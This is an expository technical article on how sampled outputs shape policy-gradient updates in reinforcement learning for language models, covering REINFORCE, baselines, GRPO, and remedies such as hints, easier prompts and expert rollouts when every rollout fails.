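# How sampled model outputs shape learning updates in reinforcement learning for language models

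## How a given target and a sampled output each produce an update

Reinforcement learning (RL) methods train a language model on text it has produced itself. The model writes several outputs for each prompt, and a program or a second model gives each output a numerical score. A training step then changes the model's parameters to make the high-scoring outputs more likely and the others less likely. Supervised training instead raises the probability of text that somebody supplies. Both kinds of training compute their updates from almost the same formula.

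A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model also defines a probability distribution over complete outputs for a given prompt. RL researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy*, and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$ under parameters $\theta$. A complete output sampled from the policy is a *rollout*, and the number that scores it is its *reward*.

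Rewards come from two main sources, reward models and verifiers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, developers use human preferences to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like an output, and then train the language model against those predictions. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy can drift towards degenerate outputs that the reward model rates highly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to outputs drawn from the first of them. When an answer can be checked, a *verifier*, a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, assigns the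 reward, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* of a course on the subject that the same algorithms serve both settings, and that developers often weaken or drop the KL penalty when a verifier supplies the reward. In the setup of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), the reward depends only on the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

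This kind of training used to be a small last step and is now a large part of the work. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on how OpenAI and Anthropic together use their computing. The share for post-training, which includes RL, rises from 5% in early 2024 to an estimated 55% at the end of 2026, while the share for pretraining, the initial pass over web text, falls from 67% to 7%. For DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, RL took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, released in October 2026, RL took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining and generated over 100 million rollouts.

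### The push from a given target

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from prompts paired with reference outputs. For a prompt $x$ with reference $y^*$, the quantity to raise is the logarithm of the reference's probability. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

so every token of the reference contributes a term of its own. A training step moves $\theta$ a short distance along the gradient of this sum, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. That vector is the direction in parameter space that makes the given output more likely, and "log-probability gradient" is a plain name for it. The technical literature calls it the score, which has nothing to do with the reward.

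A very small case shows what the vector looks like. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only B is right. Just before those probabilities the network computes three raw numbers, the logits $z_A$, $z_B$ and $z_C$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Hence $\log p_B = z_B - \log(e^{z_A} + e^{z_B} + e^{z_C})$. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives 1 minus its own probability for B, and minus its own probability for the other two:

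$$\nabla_z \log p_B = (-0.7,\ +0.8,\ -0.1).$$

SFT with B as the target pushes B's logit up by one minus B's current probability, and pushes every other option's logit down by that option's current probability. Backpropagation then carries this push to the parameters. The same model, prompt and target always give the same push.

### The push from sampled outputs

In RL nobody supplies $y^*$. The developer can only ask for a high reward on average, that is, for a large value of

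$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

With a reward of 0 or 1 this average is simply the *success rate* $p$, the probability that one rollout for the prompt earns reward 1, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out. The reward of a fixed output does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities move when the parameters do:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

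This sum runs over every possible output, which is hopelessly many. Nor can sampling estimate it as it stands, because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution and there is nothing to draw from. One line of calculus removes the difficulty. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the thing divided by the thing, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and

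$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a training program can estimate it by sampling a few rollouts, multiplying each one's log-probability gradient by its reward, and taking the mean. The estimate is correct on average for any number of rollouts, but noisy when there are few. The calculation doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the verifier can be any program.

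Williams (1992) developed this method for networks of randomly firing units and named it REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The rule changes each weight by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a reference value, and the derivative of the log-probability of the unit's output. The paper's main theorem states that if every weight has the same learning rate, the average of these changes equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward.

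The policy gradient resembles the SFT gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares them at the level of whole responses: SFT averages $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over reference outputs, while RL averages the same vector over sampled outputs, each multiplied by its reward. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) argue that most RL for language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. Their general recipe is to sample answers, compute a weight for each from the verifier's verdicts, and then make a supervised update with those weights. The code is similar too. The standard loss in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is the negative average of the summed token log-probability times a weight, which is the SFT loss when the texts are reference outputs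 and every weight is 1.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a special case of policy gradient in which the data are fixed and every weight is 1. The formula supports this, but SFT's samples do not come from the policy, which matters once baselines are used. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) draws the same parallel and describes it as a slight abuse of the notion of policy gradient.

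Back to A, B and C. Only B earns a reward, so the expected RL push has a single surviving term, the probability of sampling B times B's log-probability gradient:

$$0.2 \times (-0.7,\ +0.8,\ -0.1) = (-0.14,\ +0.16,\ -0.02).$$

This is the SFT push at a fifth of the size. The same holds whenever exactly one complete output earns the reward, however long that output is: the expected RL update equals the success rate times the SFT update towards that output. (When several outputs are right, RL leaves open which of them to favour, and the match with any one reference text breaks down.)

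### Why subtracting a baseline is allowed

Williams's rule multiplies by the reward minus a reference value. That reference is the *baseline*, and the difference is the *advantage*. A rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting something from every reward looks as if it ought to change what the model learns. On average it does not, because log-probability gradients cancel when the outputs come from the policy itself:

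$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first equality uses the logarithm identity again. The rest follows because probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in one output's probability must be offset by decreases in the others. In the small example, the log-probability gradients of A, B and C are (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) and (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). Weighted by the outputs' probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they sum to zero in every coordinate.

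It follows that for any baseline $b$ that is the same for all outputs to a prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] - b \cdot 0.$$

Williams's proof requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled output, given the input. For example, a baseline equal to each rollout's own reward would make every advantage zero and stop learning. The identity also requires sampling to be *on-policy*, meaning from the current model. If the rollouts are *off-policy*, from an older or different model, the cancellation generally fails. That can happen in large systems, where one copy of the model, the *sampler*, generates the rollouts and another, the *trainer*, receives the updates.

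SFT data are off-policy in this sense, so subtracting a baseline changes the expected update, whereas in on-policy RL it changes only the noise. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a policy gradient with a baseline of zero and proposes subtracting $b$, the model's current success probability on each question. Because the target is fixed, the subtraction does not cancel, so it multiplies the whole update for that question by $1 - b$. This changes the objective by shifting weight from questions the model has mastered to those it has not, which may well be worth doing.

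A baseline can greatly change the noise in the updates. In the A, B, C example, the variance of the update from a single rollout, summed over the three logits, is 0.182 with no baseline and 0.110 after subtracting the average reward of 0.2. If the reward were 2 for B and 1 for anything else, the expected update would stay the same, because adding 1 to every reward is equivalent to using a baseline of −1. But the variance would rise to 1.10, because every sampled A would now be pushed upwards, and B's advantage would show only in the average over many samples. Williams describes a unit that chooses between two outputs. If every reward is positive and there is no baseline, the unit performs a biased random walk and has some chance of settling on the worse output. With a baseline between the two reward values, every step favours the better one.

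The average reward is a natural baseline but not the best possible one. In the example, a baseline of about 0.5 would cut the variance further, to 0.069. Williams knew that the variance-minimising value differs from the mean and is harder to estimate, and he reported simulations by Dayan in which it sped up convergence only slightly. Subtracting the mean can also increase the variance. If the model had only two answers and gave the right one with probability 0.9, subtracting 0.9 would raise the variance from 0.002 to 0.115, because the rare wrong answer, which had produced no update before, would now produce a large one. A baseline therefore usually lowers the variance, but no theorem guarantees it. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for a related estimator and found that subtracting a baseline generally reduced the variance, especially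 when there were few rollouts.

### Comparing rollouts within a group

A baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, trains an additional network to predict the reward. That costs memory, and the predictions may be poor. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the extra network. It samples a *group* of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

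$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The update is the average of $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the group. In the basic version, every token of rollout $y_i$ gets that rollout's advantage, $A_i$. The full algorithm also limits how far one batch may move the policy.

The group mean slightly violates Williams's condition because it includes each rollout's own reward, but this only scales the advantages by a constant factor. Lambert shows that subtracting the group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage from subtracting the average of the *other* rollouts, a baseline that does satisfy the condition. In an example from Lambert's lecture, four outputs have rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Their leave-one-out advantages are +0.333, −0.333, +0.067 and −0.067. Subtracting the group mean of 0.55 instead gives +0.25, −0.25,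 +0.05 and −0.05, which are three quarters as large. With groups of 16, the advantages shrink by about 6%, which a slightly larger learning rate offsets.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a different matter, since the divisor varies from prompt to prompt and so alters how much each prompt counts. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a fraction $q$ of the group correct, the formula gives each correct rollout $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. A lone success among four gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. When all the rewards are equal, the numerator is zero for everyone and the group teaches nothing. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid 0/0.)

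### Four sampled answers

Suppose now that the model with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 samples four answers and gets A, A, A, B. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1 and their mean is 0.25. Without rescaling, each A has advantage −0.25 and B has +0.75. Averaging the four weighted log-probability gradients gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[\,3 \times (-0.25) \times (0.3, -0.2, -0.1) + 0.75 \times (-0.7, 0.8, -0.1)\,\big] = (-0.1875,\ +0.1875,\ 0).$$

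GRPO's division by the standard deviation, 0.433 here, would stretch this to (−0.433, +0.433, 0) without turning it.

C's logit gets no update from this group, although SFT and the expected RL update both pushed it down. C was not sampled, and because the advantages sum to zero, the gradient terms that would have changed its logit cancel exactly. If the group had been A, A, C, B, the update would have been (−0.125, +0.1875, −0.0625). The update raises B's logit and lowers only those of the wrong answers that were sampled. In a real network, outputs share parameters, so an unsampled output can still change as a side effect of updates to the sampled ones.

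Often there is no B at all. The chance that four draws all miss it is $0.8^4$, or 41%, and then every reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the update is nothing. The complementary figure, 59%, is the model's pass@4 on this question, *pass@k* being the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. The whole distribution is short enough to write down:

| Bs among the four | Probability | Push on B's logit |
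|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0 |

The average push is 0.12, which is the expected 0.16 times the factor of three quarters for a group of four.

So with one right answer, the two methods agree on the average direction of the update. They differ in its size and noise, and only the RL update depends on which outputs the model happened to sample. This dependence grows stronger as the model's choices narrow. *Entropy*, the average negative log-probability, measures how spread out those choices are. It is about 0.80 for the distribution here, compared with 1.10 for three equally likely answers. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to gauge how much a model still explores during RL. At very low entropy, the rollouts in a group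 are nearly identical, and so are their rewards.

Davis and Recht point out that the gap in update size can be closed by sampling until a correct answer appears, then making an ordinary supervised update on it. When there is only one right answer, this is exactly SFT, except that nobody has to supply the target. In the example, it would take five samples on average, the inverse of the one-in-five success rate. Davis and Recht call the method impractical for supervised learning, and it clearly is at a success rate of one in a million, where it would take a million samples on average.

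The difference in size is more than a matter of the learning rate, because the factor is the success rate and that varies between prompts. For a single right answer with probability $p$, SFT pushes its logit by $1 - p$ and RL, on average, by $p(1-p)$:

| Success rate | SFT push | Expected RL push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

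SFT multiplies the log-probability gradient of every example by a coefficient of 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* criticizes this use of the same coefficient for mastered and unsolved examples, but the gradient itself shrinks as the model becomes certain of the answer, so SFT already makes its largest updates where the model is most wrong. Expected-reward RL makes its largest updates at a success rate of one half, and its updates are similarly small for questions the model almost always fails and questions it almost always solves.

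Tajwar and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a standard image network, ResNet-50, to classify ImageNet photographs, a task where each input has one right answer and both methods can be used. Exact supervised training on the labels improved steadily. REINFORCE with a baseline, given a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise, made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of samples per image. More samples reduce noise, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the failure. A likelier cause is the small size of the expected RL update. A classifier guessing among a thousand classes is right about once in a thousand tries, which makes its expected RL update about a thousandth the size of the supervised one. A larger learning rate would not correct the imbalance, because it would also magnify the updates for the few images the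 network already gets right. This is a harsh test, since a pretrained language model seldom starts from random guessing, but the same arithmetic applies to a prompt that the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

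## Checking that the model sometimes succeeds, and helping it when it never does

Before training starts, a developer can sample the model on the intended prompts and count how often it earns a reward. If one rollout succeeds with probability $p$, then $G$ independent rollouts all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, and the chance that a group contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | Average rollouts per success |
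|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 10,000 |

At a success rate of 0.1, most groups of eight samples contain a correct answer to learn from, but at 0.0001, fewer than 1 in 150 groups do, even with 64 samples per group. *QuestA* (2025) proves a similar result for a whole run. If correct solutions are rarer than some threshold, a run that draws about 1/threshold samples has a constant probability of never updating the model. For example, if the success rate on a single prompt is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples all fail.

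Training does not directly reinforce a correct answer that the model never samples, and a group in which every rollout fails produces no update. An unsampled answer can become more likely only as a side effect of updates to other outputs, and several of the remedies below rely on this effect.

The success rate has to be estimated separately for each prompt. An average of 10% could mean that the model succeeds 10% of the time on every prompt, or that it always solves a tenth of the prompts and never solves the rest. In the second case, no group has mixed rewards, so the model isn't updated. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) sampled Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small 2025 model, 32 times on each problem in a common mathematics training set. The model solved fewer than half the problems even once.

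A count of zero successes does not prove that the success rate is zero. After 128 straight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 2.3%. Qu and colleagues built a set of hard problems, each of which the model had failed 128 times, and when they tested the model on them again, 0.57% of its attempts succeeded. They let these rollouts run to 32,000 tokens because a tighter limit cuts off long answers and makes solvable problems look impossible.

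### Choosing among strategies the model already has

A success rate above zero is not enough to show what a model can learn. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which reasoning methods a model had practised before RL, then observed how RL affected them. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024. It could already do ordinary arithmetic, so they gave it arithmetic modulo 11, replacing the eleven numbers with arbitrary symbols and reshuffling which symbol stood for which number in each problem.

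Half the problems were "evaluation" problems, where the task is to apply a list of steps to a starting number and find the result. The other half were "inversion" problems, where the task is to find the starting number from the steps and the result. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order. This is the natural way to solve an evaluation problem, but on an inversion problem it means building up an equation in an unknown and solving it at the end. Backward reasoning starts from the last step and undoes each one, which works well for inversion but is awkward for evaluation.

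The researchers made three versions of the model by SFT on 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. The solutions were all forward, all backward, or a random mixture that ignored the problem type. Each version then solved about 80% of new problems of that length. Next came GRPO, in groups of eight, on problems of six to nine steps. Accuracy on those longer problems changed as follows:

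| SFT solutions | Evaluation, before and after RL | Inversion, before and after RL | All, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Mixed | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The single-strategy models levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The mixed model passed 95%, mostly by learning which strategy suits which problem, which it did within about 40 training steps. It improved more slowly at executing each strategy, and needed to train on the harder problems to do so. After RL on problems of two to five steps, it scored only 60% on the longer ones. No new strategy appeared in any run.

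The entries near 11% are only slightly above the 9% expected from blind guessing among eleven possible answers. At a success rate of 11%, about six groups in ten contain a success, so GRPO was making updates on these problems, but accuracy did not change. Most of the rewards probably went to lucky guesses, which share no method that the updates could reinforce. A developer should therefore compare the measured success rate with the guessing rate and read some of the successful rollouts.

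Because Krishnamurthy and colleagues wrote the SFT solutions themselves, they could tell a new strategy from an old one, which is very hard with a model trained on the whole web. But the model was small, each condition had three runs of at most 1,000 steps, and a KL penalty held the policy near its starting point. They also trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the full network. The study therefore shows that RL can leave a gap unfilled for an entire run, but not that the same would happen with a larger model or a longer run. The learning rate also affected the result, and at five times the original rate, the mixed model finished at 54%. There is a wider dispute about whether RL ever adds abilities that the starting model lacked.

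### When every rollout fails

Encouraging more varied sampling seems to do little. Qu and colleagues added a bonus for high entropy, and the model's choices became steadily more random, but no more problems became solvable. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried methods that reward intermediate steps. One method estimates a step's value by sampling continuations from it, but the continuations also failed, so every step received a value of zero.

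The remedies with better evidence use information from outside the model. Qu and colleagues compared several on their hard problems, always testing without hints. The last column shows results on a mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| RL on 256 hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
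| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| RL on hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| RL on hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| RL on hard problems, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| The same, plus 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

Plain RL did fairly well here, which fits the earlier finding that these problems were very hard but not quite impossible for the model.

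### Supervised training first

SFT on demonstrations changes the model's output distribution before RL samples from it. The clearest example comes from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who built problems that chain several small calculations, each using the previous answer. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five if the SFT data included chains of two, but RL on the same chains produced no improvement if the data covered only the separate calculations.

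Demonstrations can also harm the model. In the table above, SFT on human solutions raised accuracy on the hard problems a little but cut the AIME score by 14 points. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write up solutions and how the model reasons. Long SFT made the model memorise the solutions and left little entropy for RL to use. When SFT was stopped early, the model did not write reliably in either style. RL after SFT solved almost no more of the hard problems than RL alone.

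Demonstrations in the model's own style avoid a style mismatch but can still make its outputs less varied. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, sampled each hard problem until the model found one correct solution, then trained on those solutions before RL. This was their strongest baseline, but entropy fell as low as 0.01 during RL, and pass@64 began to drop after about 100 steps. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, found that SFT on reference solutions helped slightly. The model scored 33.1% on held-out problems after SFT and GRPO, compared with 30.1% after GRPO alone with the same computing budget.

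The model never sees the demonstrations again after SFT, so there is no help to withdraw. RL starts from whatever range of behaviour the model has after training on them.

### Easier prompts

Adding easier prompts changes what the model practises on, and relies on shared parameters to carry the skill over to the harder prompts. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on a puzzle in which the model is given a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and must find the route from the centre to a given tip. With ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, before or after training with each of four RL methods. When half the training puzzles had five branches of five nodes each, ordinary RL taught the model to solve the large ones too.

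Puzzles that were too easy did not help, because the model learned habits that don't work on the large graph. When there were only two branches, it learned to explore two and then answer, and when each branch had only two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Training on all the sizes together worked, so in this case nobody had to guess the right difficulty in advance.

Qu and colleagues found, by contrast, that adding 1,000 easy mathematics problems to the training data cut pass@1 on hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. They attribute this to "ray interference", in which updates favour prompts that already earn rewards and progress on the others stalls. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, training worked better when the two were closely related than when they were unrelated.

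The two results are compatible. The same search procedure solves graphs of every size, but two competition problems may have very little in common. The starting points also differed. The graph puzzle alone gave RL nothing to learn from, so any transfer was a gain. The hard mathematics problems already produced occasional successes, which the easy ones could crowd out. When easier prompts do work, the model ends up solving the original task without help.

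### Partial solutions and hints

To give the model a hint, the training program adds the opening of a known solution to the prompt. The model continues from there, and the verifier grades the result. The update covers only the tokens that the model wrote, so the model is not trained to produce the hint. However, the update raises $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h)$, the probability of a good continuation $y$ given prompt $x$ and hint $h$, while the developer wants the model to answer $x$ well without the hint.

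The gain carries over to unhinted problems in several experiments. Qu and colleagues trained on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems, where each hint was the shortest opening that let the starting model succeed once. Unhinted pass@16 rose from 32.9% to 42.5%. When the mixture included 1,000 easy problems, the hints prevented most of the damage those problems would otherwise have caused. Without easy problems, the effect on pass@1 was only about two points.

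Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy on unhinted problems rose even when every training problem included a hint, although this took many more steps when the hints were very long. In their main experiment, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on 1,000 problems that it had failed 512 times each. With hints from correct solutions, it reached the same accuracy as SFT followed by RL using about half the computation, including the computation used to find those solutions, and its final accuracy on the unhinted problems was about 45 points higher.

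Copying the hints does not explain this. On one problem, nearly 90% of the early answers used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the hints mentioned. RL made that approach less common and increased the use of another that had appeared in under 2% of answers. The same shift appeared in unhinted answers. Qu and colleagues think transfer happens when the model revisits the given steps and so passes through reasoning it could have reached by itself. When they told the model not to restate any of the hint, it did better with hints and worse without them.

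As the model improves, a hint of fixed length gives away too much. Beliaev adjusted the length during training to keep about half the rollouts successful, then shrank the hints to nothing over roughly the last fifth of the run. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 48.2% of held-out problems, compared with 36.2% for hints of fixed length and 30.1% for plain GRPO. Keeping the hints until the end still gave 44.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on withdrawing them gradually. Beliaev also reports that the final model solved about 17% of the problems it had originally failed in all sixteen attempts. The original model could probably have solved some of those problems with more attempts, though, because sixteen failures are only weak evidence that it would never succeed.

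According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), Baidu used the technique on a large production model, adding partial reasoning sketches to hard prompts and reducing them as the model improved. However, *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) warns that exposing reference solutions can steer a model towards paths that do not generalise. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem by training a second model to write hints. This model is given one of the failed rollouts and a reference solution, and is rewarded only for hints whose learning signal is likely to transfer to the unhinted question.

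### Guidance after a wrong attempt

A teacher model can also help partway through a rollout. In *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the learning model answers first. If the answer is wrong, the teacher comments on the mistake and the learning model tries again with its failed attempt and the comment in context. The training distribution now consists of conversations, and only the learning model's tokens enter the update.

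This creates an incentive to wait for the comment. Liu and colleagues therefore give assisted answers a smaller reward. A correct later attempt earns the average reward of all earlier attempts in the batch. If the model solves 40 of 100 problems at the first attempt, a correct second attempt earns 0.4. If it then solves 30 of the remaining 60, the total reward is 40 + 30 × 0.4 = 52 over 160 attempts, so a correct third attempt earns 52/160, or 0.325.

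The teacher's help improved results only when the reward for assisted answers was discounted. On four sets of science questions, ordinary RL brought Qwen3-4B-Instruct to an average of 73.9%. Guidance from a stronger teacher raised the average to 76.2% with the discount, but full reward for assisted answers lowered it to 70.6%, because the model got better at using help and not at working alone. Showing the teacher the correct answer usually hurt as well, partly because the teacher leaked it. The starting model already scored 54.8% on these questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about prompts on which the model never succeeds.

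### Rollouts from a stronger model

The most direct remedy is to add successful runs from another source to the group. *MAG* (2026) describes an agent that operates live websites. Ten attempts to train it with plain GRPO produced no sustained gain because it never completed most tasks even once. The developers then added saved expert runs to the groups.

Suppose a group contains six failed rollouts and one expert success. The mean reward is 1/7, so the expert rollout has an advantage of +0.86 and each failure has −0.14. The update makes the expert's text more likely, much as SFT would, but it also makes the model's own attempts less likely. Without the expert rollout, those failures would all have zero advantage and no effect. Because the group no longer comes entirely from the current policy, the baseline's contribution to the update no longer cancels in expectation, and rollouts from another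 model need separate corrections.

In *Beyond On-Policy Exploration*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions across a text instead of writing from left to right, on groups of four of its own rollouts and two from a larger model. On Sudoku, its own rollouts initially earned 0.08 on average and the larger model's earned 0.99. The mean of the whole group was then about 0.38, so nearly all of the model's own rollouts scored below average. With this shared mean as the baseline, the model's answers shrank towards zero length and training collapsed. Training was stable when the model's own rollouts had a separate baseline and the larger model's rollouts counted at their full reward.

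With that change, the model filled 91.2% of empty Sudoku cells correctly in one try, compared with 25.2% for the best method without external rollouts. The larger model was not used during testing, so the trained model keeps this gain without its help. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed on two other tasks, an arithmetic puzzle and a set of mathematics problems. Imitating the same kind of external rollouts through SFT also produced much of the Sudoku gain, peaking at 83.2%, compared with 89.5% for the mixed groups after they had used the same amount of external data.

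For ordinary language models, results are mixed. Qu and colleagues could not get a method of this type to train stably on human solutions. *MOER* (2026) identifies entropy collapse as a key problem with mixing expert rollouts into GRPO groups. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the expert's influence by crediting expert-guided rollouts only for how much they beat the model's own average, and by reducing their weight as training goes on.

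## Choosing the prompts, the number of outputs and the sampling temperature

With a success rate of $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$, and in both cases the group teaches nothing. The rewards in a group therefore differ with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
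| 0.01 or 0.99 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. At the common group size of eight, all outputs would receive the same reward in 44% of groups.

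Mixed groups also differ in how much they teach. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for a group with $k$ correct rollouts is exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the wrong rollouts, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each correct rollout has advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one $-k/(G\sigma)$, so both averages end up with the coefficient $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$, which equals $\sigma$. In a group of eight, a single success gives a coefficient of 0.33 and an even split gives 0.5. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation the coefficient is $\sigma^2$, or 0.11 and 0.25 for the same two groups.

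These are reasons to choose prompts that the model solves about half the time. A developer can select them before training, which requires sampling enough outputs for each candidate prompt to estimate the model's success rate. But these rates change as the model learns. If the list is fixed at the start, the model soon masters many of the prompts on it, and the list leaves out harder ones that the model could by then learn from.

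*DiffGate* (2026) tested how much uniform groups matter by cutting the group size from 16 to 4 while keeping the training budget fixed. GRPO's average score fell by 1.9 points across four settings, and by 3.3 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics. A method that also learns from a teacher model, and so still gets a training signal when every rollout fails, lost 1.2 and 1.6 points respectively.

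### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced *dynamic sampling*. The training program generates rollouts for more prompts than it needs and discards the uniform groups until mixed groups fill the batch. Without this, the number of useful prompts per batch shrinks as the model improves, and the updates become smaller and noisier. With Qwen2.5-32B, dynamic sampling raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. It was added after several other changes, so its effect alone may differ from this eight-point gain.

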